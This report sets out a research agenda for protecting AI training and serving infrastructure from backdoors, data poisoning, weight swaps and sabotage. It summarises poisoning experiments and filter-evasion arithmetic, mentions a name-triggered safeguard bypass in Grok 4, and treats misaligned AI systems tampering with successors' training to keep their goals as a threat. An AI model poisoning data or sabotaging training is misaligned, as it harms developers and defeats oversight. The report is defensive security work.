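# Securing AI training and deployment infrastructure against backdoors and sabotage: open problems and a research agenda

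## How a frontier model is built and served, and who might tamper with it

Securing AI training and deployment infrastructure is the part of computer security that deals with secret changes to an AI model, or to anything used to build or run one. The targets are the text a model learns from, the software that trains it, the file of numbers that training produces, and the machines that train and run the model. Someone who tampers with these can make the model worse or make it work for somebody other than its owner. Most of the defences come from ordinary computer security, but nobody can yet inspect a large language model the way a reviewer inspects a program, so a secret change may well remain in place.

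Backdoors and sabotage are most worrying in frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Frontier developers publish little about how they build these models. The steps are easier to see in OLMo 2, a family of fairly small models that the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released with their training data and settings. Frontier developers follow broadly the same steps at a much larger scale.

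### From collected text to a running service

To build a frontier model, developers first gather text by crawling web pages and public code and buying collections from commercial aggregators. The US research organisation RAND pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers therefore have less exclusive control over their training data. Anyone who can publish a web page can attempt data poisoning, which means placing or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants.

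An attacker's text has to get past filtering programs, which discard spam, duplicates and text that looks harmful, along with some good text by mistake. The share of harmless items that a filter wrongly flags, called its false-positive rate, limits how strict the filter can be, because discarding too much good text makes the model worse. The text used to pre-train OLMo 2 came to 22.4 terabytes, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025).

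In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in its training text. This runs on a cluster of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic involved. RAND estimated that training GPT-4, now an old model, took thousands of chip-years. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to any input. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, often with the optimiser's state (the training algorithm's running record of its recent adjustments). The whole process depends on outside code, build tools and package registries, together called the software supply chain, and a compromised library can end up running on every machine in the cluster.

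Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter stage on better text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes one such run on the smallest OLMo 2 model, and its settings give an idea of how many parts need protecting. The run started from the weights and optimiser state in AI2's checkpoint at step 1,907,359. It read 576 data files in an order set by a random seed, followed AI2's published configuration, and saved a new checkpoint every 1,000 updates. Changing any one of these would give a different model. To check such a run by deterministic replay, which means re-running part of it to reproduce the same weights bit for bit, an auditor has to fix all of them and more.

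Some of the text at this stage comes from other models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on OLMo 2's successor, describes a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens that includes synthetic mathematics problems. The team also removed material that overlapped with its evaluation tests, because a model that has seen the answers will score well even if it lacks the skill being tested. Both practices make provenance important, meaning a checkable record of where data, code or weights came from and what people did to them.

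Post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a grading program or another model rewards the good attempts. OLMo 2 used about 939,000 examples, 378,000 pairs and 29,900 reinforcement-learning samples for these steps, far less data than pre-training uses. Olmo 3 used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown in which 302,406 of them come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and chatbots.

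Developers often post-train one base model into several different models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three post-training paths from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that goes straight to reinforcement learning. Anything an attacker planted in the base could carry over to all three, although post-training may remove it.

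Evaluators test the finished checkpoint for ability and for dangerous behaviour, and somebody approves it for release. A careful developer applies multi-party authorisation, a rule that a change takes effect only when two or more people approve it. Engineers then copy the weights to the servers that will answer users, where they run alongside a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and filters that screen inputs and outputs. An attacker who reaches this stage can carry out a swap attack, replacing the weights, a filter or the system prompt with a compromised version, without touching the training data. RAND considered that models need protection in five settings: training, research on trained models, use inside the company, the public service, and copies that run on another organisation's premises, where the developer no longer controls the machines.

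### Sabotage and subversion

Security engineers divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply these to AI in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. Stealing a copy of the weights breaches confidentiality but may leave the original model unchanged. An outage breaches availability. Integrity means that a model, its data and its infrastructure contain no secret or unauthorised changes, and someone can breach it without stealing anything or causing an outage. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three because outages immediately cost companies revenue and RAND has already studied theft in detail.

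Attacks on integrity differ in what the attacker wants. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Infrastructure sabotage slows, stops or corrupts the systems that train or serve models, for instance through a planted bug that wastes weeks of computing. Banerjee and Aarne leave infrastructure sabotage out of their scope but think it quite plausible in a race between the United States and China. In a post for The Substrate, the institute's newsletter on compute policy, Banerjee cites the precedent of Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the US and Israel that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Model sabotage should be easier to notice than most tampering, because benchmark scores fall. But Banerjee seems right to add that an attack might hurt real work without affecting the benchmarks, and that a developer who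 sees a drop may still struggle to find its cause.

Model subversion makes the model itself serve the attacker's ends. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three forms, which in practice differ in how hard they are to find.

Systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, shows up in ordinary use, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politics. The authors worry about it least, though they admit people will disagree about what counts as neutral.

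A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. For example, a coding model might write sound code except in projects that look like US government work. Testers who never supply the trigger see nothing wrong. Banerjee explains that a broad trigger does more damage but will probably go off during testing, while a narrow one stays hidden but affects only the few places where it occurs. A narrow trigger is still dangerous if one use is enough, as with a password that removes a very capable model's refusals.

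There is little evidence of backdoors outside the laboratory, and what exists is somewhat unclear. The report says a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator deliberately backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through text in public code repositories. Banerjee's post, written while a longer report was still in progress, instead describes xAI's Grok 4, which had apparently absorbed so many of Pliny's published jailbreaks that typing his name switched off its safeguards. Banerjee calls that inadvertent and says he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning repositories. Either case would show that public text can create a working trigger in a commercial model, but only the DeepSeek case would show someone doing it deliberately.

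A secret loyalty is a model's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organization. Banerjee and Aarne are most concerned about a sophisticated form, in which the model needs no trigger and plans on its patron's behalf across many situations. They think the attack method might be the same as for a backdoor, and that the difference is how capable the model is. When they wrote, they judged that models could not yet scheme in this way but might soon be able to. Banerjee's case for the danger depends on two assumptions, that training can reliably instil a chosen disposition and that its presence is hard to prove. He finds both plausible but is fairly unsure of them. If the first is false, the attacker cannot count on the model's loyalty, and if the second is false, a good audit would expose it.

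### Why reading the weights does not help

A programmer specifies in source code what a program will do. If someone adds a line that lets anyone with a certain username log in without a password, a reviewer can find that line, understand it and delete it.

A model has no such line. In the simplest version of training, the software takes a batch of text, computes a loss *L* (a measure of how badly the model predicted that batch), and moves every weight *w* slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

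*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size and ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. A poisoned document shares its batch with many harmless ones, so it contributes a small part of one adjustment to billions of weights. Later batches adjust the same weights again, and the finished model contains only the total of these adjustments. No weight is set by the poisoned document alone, and the weights that produce the hidden behaviour also help with grammar and arithmetic. Researchers can probe a model's internals for signs of tampering, but this is quite unlike reading code, and the methods are experimental and their results uncertain.

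Cruder tampering leaves traces. Banerjee and Aarne point out that if an attacker disables weights by setting them to zero, the zeros remain in the model. They add that random noise in the weights makes the loss jump above the values logged with earlier checkpoints. Banerjee would not be surprised if developers in a hurry did not compare the loss with those values.

Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights file, so much of the defence is checking that the file is the right one. The basic tool is the hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. In practice, any change to the file changes its hash. Under the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) already uses hashes this way, recording one for each downloaded model so that others can confirm they have the same version.

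An attacker who can replace both a file and its recorded hash will pass the hash check. A cryptographic signature addresses this by proving that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. For example, a release manager might sign the hash of the approved checkpoint. If every server refuses weights without a valid signature, an attacker also needs the signing key to substitute other weights.

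Attestation extends the idea to running machines through a signed statement, usually from hardware, of which software or model is running. An accelerator might use a key installed at the factory to sign a hash of the software it loaded at start-up. The operator then compares that hash with an approved list. All three techniques have the same limit. If somebody poisons a model during training and the developer then signs it, the signature is still valid.

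### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the likeliest attackers. A state can break into networks, recruit employees, compromise suppliers and deceive staff, and money hardly constrains it. Exposure deters states because it damages diplomatic relations and may bring sanctions or retaliation. States also hesitate to use up a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to its vendor) on a minor target. How well the fear of exposure works depends on whether the victim can identify the attacker, and a poisoned web page doesn't show who poisoned it.

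An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it. Insiders reach the training data and systems directly and know where the monitoring is weak. Some are senior executives, who can override controls, explain away unusual access and pressure the people reviewing it. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely. Insiders risk prosecution and civil suits, although Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested US computer-fraud law against an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave them.

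The report also includes misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, among the possible attackers. AI companies use their own models to write code and want them to do research, so such a model could find chances to tamper with the training of its successor. If caught, it faces retraining, modification or decommissioning, but it is unclear whether this would deter it, because wanting to keep its goals gives it a reason to tamper as well as a reason to avoid getting caught. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of the time probably could not carry out such an attack, but defenders planning for later models should not rely on that. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, treats misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat, though its first version contains no measures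 specific to them.

Terrorist groups have small budgets and moderate skill at best, which mostly limits them to poisoning public data. They face prosecution or military retaliation. The authors think these groups are moderately likely to attempt an attack and less likely than a state to succeed, but note that AI help with hacking could narrow the gap.

The list omits ordinary criminals on the grounds that ransomware and theft pay better than backdoors. This reasoning holds for subversion but is less convincing for infrastructure sabotage, since a ransomware attack on a training cluster would be a form of it.

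### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reproduces the definitions unchanged.

| Category | People and time | Budget up to | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
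| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with less expertise but real access | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
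| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The figures describe individual operations, and one country can run operations of every size. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Insiders and crime syndicates share a row because defending against them takes similar investment, though the defenses only partly overlap. The table has no row for misaligned AI systems, and a chief executive who can switch off the controls fits poorly in OC3.

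Each category has a matching security level (SL), and each level includes the measures of those below it. An SL3 system can likely thwart OC3 operations, which include insider attacks, so a company at SL2 has no specific defenses against its own staff. The standard is worded more weakly for SL5, a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), written by people who helped devise the levels, says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against an OC5 attack.

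RAND designed the security levels to prevent theft of weights and expressly set integrity aside, so they only partly apply to tampering. Many of the measures, such as access control, supplier vetting and limits on who can handle the weights, also protect against tampering. Others rely on a thief having to move terabytes of data out of the building. SL4, for example, calls for hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave. This cap does not stop someone from poisoning a model, because they only need to get a small amount of data in.

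## Deciding which parts are most exposed

A developer cannot guard every part of its pipeline equally well. RAND chose the measures on its scale to stop theft, so defending against tampering requires a separate ranking of the parts. One reasonable way to rank them is by who can change each part without breaking in, how anyone would notice a change, how long the change would last, how many systems it would reach, and whether anyone could undo it.

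### The five questions

Legitimate access matters because breaking into the developer's network is often the hardest and riskiest step of an attack. Anyone can publish a web page, while only a few engineers can overwrite a stored checkpoint. An attacker who hijacks the account of someone maintaining an outside package also doesn't need to break into the developer's network.

It is harder to judge how a change would show up in an AI system than in ordinary software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI systems tend to get worse silently instead of crashing, and that monitoring built around delays and error rates cannot trace a change in behaviour to its cause. It cites a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public changelog. The paper does not suggest that anyone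 tampered with GPT-4, but sabotage could have looked the same from outside.

How long a compromise lasts and how far it spreads vary just as widely. A malicious system prompt lasts only until engineers replace it, whereas a backdoor in a base model may last as long as the model and could pass to later ones through synthetic training data. *SoK* (Thapa, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, warns of common-mode risk, in which otherwise independent organisations fail together because they rely on the same compromised component.

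The answers combine roughly like this:

*E* = *p* × (*r* × *T* + *u*)

Here *E* is the expected loss from one part over a year, *p* is the chance that someone tampers with it in that year, *r* is the harm per day across all affected systems, *T* is the number of days before someone notices the change or it lapses by itself, and *u* is the cost of undoing the change.

An example with invented numbers shows how much duration and repair cost can affect *E*. Suppose *p* is 0.1 for both a system prompt and the public training data. A bad prompt does 10 units of harm a day, lasts one day and costs 1 unit to fix, so *E* is 1.1. A narrow backdoor does only 1 unit of harm a day, but it lasts 200 days and costs 300 units to remove by retraining, so *E* is 50. The formula assumes harm builds up steadily, which is wrong for a backdoor that does all its damage in one use.

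### A worked example

The entries below are for a hypothetical developer that trains a frontier model on rented accelerators, buys some of its data, learns from users' ratings and serves the model to the public. They are this report's own judgments, not published ratings, and a real developer would fill in some of them differently.

| Part | Who can change it without breaking in | How a change would show | How long it lasts | What it reaches | Undoing it |
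|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Anyone who can publish text or code | Hardly at all, if the trigger is narrow | The life of the base model, unless post-training removes it | Every model built on that base | Retrain, if anyone can find the bad documents |
| Vendor data | The vendor's staff and subcontractors | Spot checks, which disguised examples may pass | Until the developer retrains without it | Models trained on that batch, perhaps other customers' too | Drop the batch and repeat the affected stage |
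| Post-training data | Data staff and researchers; users, through ratings | Human review, which is feasible because the sets are small | Until the next post-training run | Models from that post-training path | Repeat post-training from a clean base |
| Data filters | The engineers who maintain them | Known-bad test samples start getting through | Until someone restores the filter, longer for text already learned | Every dataset the filter screens | Quick for the filter, slow for the model |
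| Outside software | Maintainers of thousands of packages | A public alert for crude malware; little for a subtle bug | Until the next clean version; stolen keys work until someone revokes them | Every machine that installs it, at many companies | Reinstall and replace keys; perhaps repeat a run |
| Stored weights | A few staff with write access | A changed hash, if someone compares it | Until someone reloads a clean copy | Every server that loads the file | Easy with a clean checkpoint |
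| Accelerators and firmware | Manufacturers, suppliers, data-centre staff | Failed attestation, or errors that look like wear | Until reinstallation for firmware; the chip's life for hardware | Every job on the affected machines | Replace parts; distrust past results |
| Serving configuration | Deployment engineers | A difference from the approved settings, or odd answers | Until the next rollout | All users of the service at once | Minutes, though users keep the answers they got |
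| Evaluation code | Evaluation researchers | Hardly at all, because a broken test can look like a good score | Until someone reviews the code | Every release decision that relies on it | Fix and rerun, perhaps after release |

Public web data and outside software are the most exposed, because nobody controls who publishes on the web and a developer cannot know everyone who writes the software it uses. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and draw on 11,508 packages when indirect dependencies are included. The total is about 392 million lines of code.

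Stored weights and serving configuration affect every user, but they rank fairly low because engineers can restore them quickly if somebody regularly compares them with the approved versions. Without that comparison, *T* could go from hours to months, and a swapped model would rank near the top.

Filters and evaluation code should rank higher than their own rows suggest, because the developer uses them to notice tampering elsewhere. A broken test suite raises *T* for several other parts at once. The settings of data-collection software belong in the same group. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing a routing rule or a retry policy can alter what a training set contains, even if its sources and the training code stay the same.

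### Data first, then swapped weights

Banerjee and Aarne also rank training data first, for both sabotage and subversion. Outsiders can poison pre-training data, although they cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Poisoning post-training data usually takes an insider, but the insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly because they associate poisoning with the open web. Outsiders may also be able to poison post-training data by abusing the user ratings that some developers train on.

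Laboratory evidence supports this ranking better than field evidence does. Anthropic researchers backdoored models of up to 13 billion parameters with just 250 documents. But Banerjee investigated Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites with millions of articles aimed at AI crawlers, and found no good evidence that it had changed any model through training. In a preliminary study he cites, 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and references to Pravda sites appeared almost only on narrow topics with little reliable coverage. Data poisoning is in the ranking because it is easy to attempt and hard to find, rather than because of any record of serious damage.

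Banerjee and Aarne's other main concern is swap attacks, because even careful handling of the training data does not prevent such attacks. They rank direct edits to the weights as a low concern, because zeroing weights or adding noise leaves traces that are easy to detect.

This reason holds for the two edits they discuss. The logged loss is an average over a validation set, which is text held back from training. An attacker who wants to make the model worse at most things has to raise that average, so greater damage is easier to see in the logs.

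A small, targeted edit can leave the average validation loss almost unchanged. If the edit affects a fraction *f* of the validation tokens and raises the loss on each by *δ*, the average rises by *f* × *δ*. Suppose the validation set has 10 million tokens, the trigger affects 100 of them, and the loss on each goes up by 5. The average then rises by 0.00005, which nobody would notice on a chart where the loss is around 2. If the trigger never occurs in the validation set, the edit can change the loss only through side effects on ordinary text, and the attacker can test for those beforehand.

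So the loss curve is the wrong check for targeted edits. Comparing hashes is the right check for a stored checkpoint, but during training the weights change constantly and there is no fixed hash to compare them with, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. Targeted edits therefore belong with swap attacks. The two are hard to tell apart anyway, since an attacker could make the replacement weights by briefly fine-tuning the legitimate ones.

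### Bugs planted in training systems

The ranking changes once it includes infrastructure sabotage, which Banerjee and Aarne leave out.

An attacker who only wants to waste a competitor's time doesn't need the model to learn anything, so the uncertainty over whether poisoned text survives filtering doesn't matter here. For this kind of attack, outside software and firmware move up the ranking, probably level with or above public data. The table above also needs a row for the developer's own training code.

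Large training runs slow down and fail for ordinary reasons, so developers may mistake a planted bug or a disguised hardware fault for an ordinary problem. Fixing the bug might take an hour, but the developer cannot get back the weeks of computing it wasted. In a race between two states, causing that delay could be the attack's whole purpose.

Secrecy also helps against sabotage. *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that theft of algorithmic secrets can expose a company to better-informed sabotage. An attacker who has read the training code presumably has a better idea of which deliberate bugs would look like mistakes.

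### The case for putting theft first

RAND's 2024 report put the theft of weights first, partly because stolen weights are so valuable. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas RAND put the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who co-wrote the report, adds that the developer can no longer monitor the model once a thief runs it independently.

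RAND's other reason is that weights are feasible to protect. They are large files that few people need to read in full, so a developer can keep them behind restricted interfaces. Developers have much less control over training data.

The argument based on the weights' value to an attacker is strong, particularly because nobody can recall a stolen copy, while a developer with a clean checkpoint can reverse a swap. But RAND compared weights with other things worth keeping secret, and did not compare theft with tampering. For integrity, the feasibility argument supports the opposite priority, because the lack of control over training data that gave RAND a reason to focus elsewhere also makes that data so exposed to poisoning.

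RAND's newer work is still about secrecy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. They accept that a developer may protect different assets to different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. A developer could reasonably do the same for integrity, for example by controlling evaluation code more strictly than vendor data, but nobody has yet defined integrity levels.

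Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, lists "model confidentiality and integrity" as a single item among five neglected problems in AI security, so she doesn't choose between the two. She selected problems by how important they seemed and how few people worked on them, so her list is a guide to where another researcher would help rather than to which part of a pipeline is weakest.

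Chaver counted 30 to 40 people on work such as implementing SL5, and 30 to 50 on work such as data provenance and threat models for sabotage. By those figures, integrity isn't obviously more neglected than theft, which doesn't fit well with Banerjee and Aarne's view that integrity gets the least attention. But the figures are rough. Chaver calls her investigation relatively shallow, and her counts don't show how much time each person spends on the problem.

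Treating theft and sabotage as one problem makes sense for stored weights, because the same limits on access hinder both stealing the weights and swapping them. It works less well for public data, because keeping the finished model secret doesn't stop a stranger from poisoning a web page. A developer could plan for theft and swaps of the weights together, but would need a separate budget for securing data and outside software.

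### What the incident record leaves out

Reported attacks from 2026 suggest yet another order, with outside software at the top and passwords and keys as the target. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that attackers stole credentials in both of that year's compromises of LiteLLM, a tool for calling many AI models through one interface. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that soon after the October attack, the thieves tried stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could use. They seem to have wanted to use the models, not alter them. But a stolen login might also open the storage where a developer keeps its data or weights, so credential theft could be the first step in tampering.

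These incidents are good evidence that outside software is exposed, but they do little to show that tampering with models is rare, because credential theft is much easier to discover. Any security company can examine malware in a public package, and thieves leave traces when they use stolen credentials. A poisoned document provides neither kind of evidence, and the developer may mistake its effect for an ordinary flaw in the model.

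Banerjee describes this as survivorship bias. His examples of state sabotage include Operation Merlin, in which the CIA fed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. He suspects that the public never hears about the most successful operations. Victims dislike admitting a compromise, and attackers have no reason to announce one. Attackers may also destroy the evidence. In the October LiteLLM attack, the intruder used one hijacked account to delete workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

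The absence of publicly known tampering is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose each successful case has a 2% chance of becoming public, again an invented figure. If there had been 20 cases, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If there had been no cases, it would be 100%. Public silence therefore favours "none" over "twenty" by only about three to two. It is not evidence for twenty cases either, and a developer who treats it as a sign of successful sabotage could justify any amount of spending.

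Nobody can yet estimate *p* or *T* for a frontier developer from real data. Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises in which US intelligence teams test developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison frontier models. These exercises could provide initial measurements of *T* if the testers plant harmless changes and count the days until someone finds them. They would be much less useful for estimating *p*, which depends on what real attackers decide to do.

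## Detecting poisoned training data

The risk from public data depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs and how much of it a developer can find before training starts. A simple backdoor seems to require very little, and some kinds of poisoned data look harmless even to a reviewer who knows what to look for.

### How much poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for the backdoors it tested, the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more of it. For a trillion-token corpus, even 0.1% is a billion tokens, which would be hard to insert unnoticed.

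They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document paired a trigger phrase with random tokens, so a backdoored model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

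The team measured gibberish by perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model chooses between at each step, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poisoned share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack.

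The same pattern held on a different task, in which they resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a halfway checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had processed. Packing many of them into one batch made the attack less efficient, and they suspect that success depends on the number of separate weight updates that include some poison. The poisoning rate may also matter so little because harmless documents never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model learned about it.

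Souly and colleagues tested one harmful behaviour, but only in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The pre-training experiments covered only gibberish and language switching, so the results don't show that 250 web pages can remove a frontier model's refusals. More complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code in certain projects, might need more poisoned examples.

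Souly and colleagues also used models far smaller than frontier ones and did not put the poisoned base models through realistic post-training. The evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training is mixed. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

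Getting 250 poisoned documents onto the web is easy. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical pre-training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the poisoned share that worked on the 13-billion-parameter model.

### What a filter would have to achieve

Banerjee and Aarne worked out what these numbers mean for a filter on a much larger model. They imagine one with 5 trillion parameters and the same 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. They take 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each as enough for a backdoor, or 287,500 tokens, and suppose that the filter catches 99.9% of poison. If *K* is the amount that has to survive and *t* is the share the filter catches, the attacker has to get *N* poisoned tokens into the collected text:

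*N* = *K* / (1 − *t*) = 287,500 / 0.001 ≈ 287 million

The attacker would need 250,000 documents, which is only 0.00029% of the corpus. If the filter caught 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker would need 25,000. The Pravda network has published millions of articles, so the number of documents required would not by itself stop a state.

The calculation assumes that a result from a 13-billion-parameter model holds for a model nearly 400 times larger. It also assumes shorter documents than the 1,680-token average in the paper by Souly and colleagues. Using that average would raise the total to 420 million tokens but leave the number of documents unchanged.

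A more doubtful assumption is that the filter has a 99.9% chance of catching each document, independently of the others. Real filters fail on particular kinds of text. An attacker who finds a style that the filter always lets through needs only 250 documents in that style. If all 250,000 documents instead follow one template that the filter recognises, probably none will get through. The 287 million figure therefore applies to an attacker who writes varied poison without knowing how the filter works. An attacker who can test documents against the filter beforehand could need only a thousandth as much. This is the main reason for keeping filters secret, which the next section discusses.

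Banerjee and Aarne also set the false-positive rate to zero, as they acknowledge. Suppose instead that it is 1%. The filter then discards about a trillion harmless tokens along with 287 million poisoned ones, and the poisoned share of what it flags is

287 million / (1 trillion + 287 million) ≈ 0.029%

If poisoned and harmless documents are about the same length, someone who reads 10,000 flagged documents will find about three that are poisoned. For half of the flagged text to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about three in a million.

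Discarding everything the filter flags without reading it could weaken a model at specific tasks. Losing 1% of a corpus at random would probably do little harm, but false positives are not random. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran four ready-made safety filters over training data for AI agents. One of them, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, flagged 51.8% of the harmless customer-service records because they contained details such as addresses and card numbers. Discarding those records would leave the model with much less practice at customer service.

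### Poison that looks harmless

The filter arithmetic assumes that poison differs visibly from ordinary text, as the gibberish documents do. Several results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that poison can also look like ordinary text.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then often named the cat as its favourite animal. A filter that looks for content about cats would not flag such data.

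The effect is real but seems rather fragile. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but much less consistently in open-weight models. It nearly vanished when researchers trained Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on numbers from GPT-4o. The usual explanation is that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, went further and questioned whether the effect occurs in ordinary training at all. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W*₀ alone and trains a small correction to them:

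*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*) × *BA*

Here *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *α* scales the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complex the correction can be. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 number sequences per dataset and varied *r*. In one test, the model named the wolf 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead of a correction, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing. At rank 32, removing the prompt lowered the rate to 12.9%.

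This effect may therefore pose little risk to a developer who updates all the weights. But the experiments do not fully support the claim in the paper's title. The strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could study only open-weight models, where the effect was weaker.

#### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction to related models. They had a teacher model answer prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, while secretly favouring one of four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They asked for short answers, which left less room for the bias to show. Then they deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the subject, and every answer in which a judge model detected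 any favour towards it. The remaining data, including one sample that explains what an API is in three words, looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief.

Students trained on this data still picked up the preference, even when a different company had made the teacher. Each student answered 50 variants of "Name your favourite ___". After training on data from Google's Gemma 3, with a random tenth of the samples removed as a control, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of its answers. Models trained on a clean version of the data almost never named the target.

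A judge model used to filter the data flagged no more than 5.8% of the samples for any subject, even though it had a full account of the attack, including the target and the teacher. After that filtering, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 66% of the time. In most cases, the attack survived every one of the eleven defences tested, counting the control.

Having another model paraphrase every answer looks like a partial but unreliable defence. It cut GPT-4.1 Mini's mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24% and of Catholicism from 66% to 32%, although mentions of the UK rose from 36% to 52%. With only 50 questions per test, a difference of ten points may be chance, but a fall of 54 points is not. The paper calls the effect of the best defences marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing.

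Phantom Transfer is much less alarming for pre-training because its strength depends on the share of poisoned samples, not the count, which is the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found. A set of 5,000 samples with 2,000 poisoned worked about as well as a set of 10,000 with 4,000 poisoned. Most of the paper's datasets were entirely poisoned, and a version in which mentions of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism used 25,000 poisoned samples out of 50,000. An outsider who controls a few web pages cannot poison that large a share of a training set, but a data vendor, an insider on the post-training team or a compromised model that generates synthetic data could.

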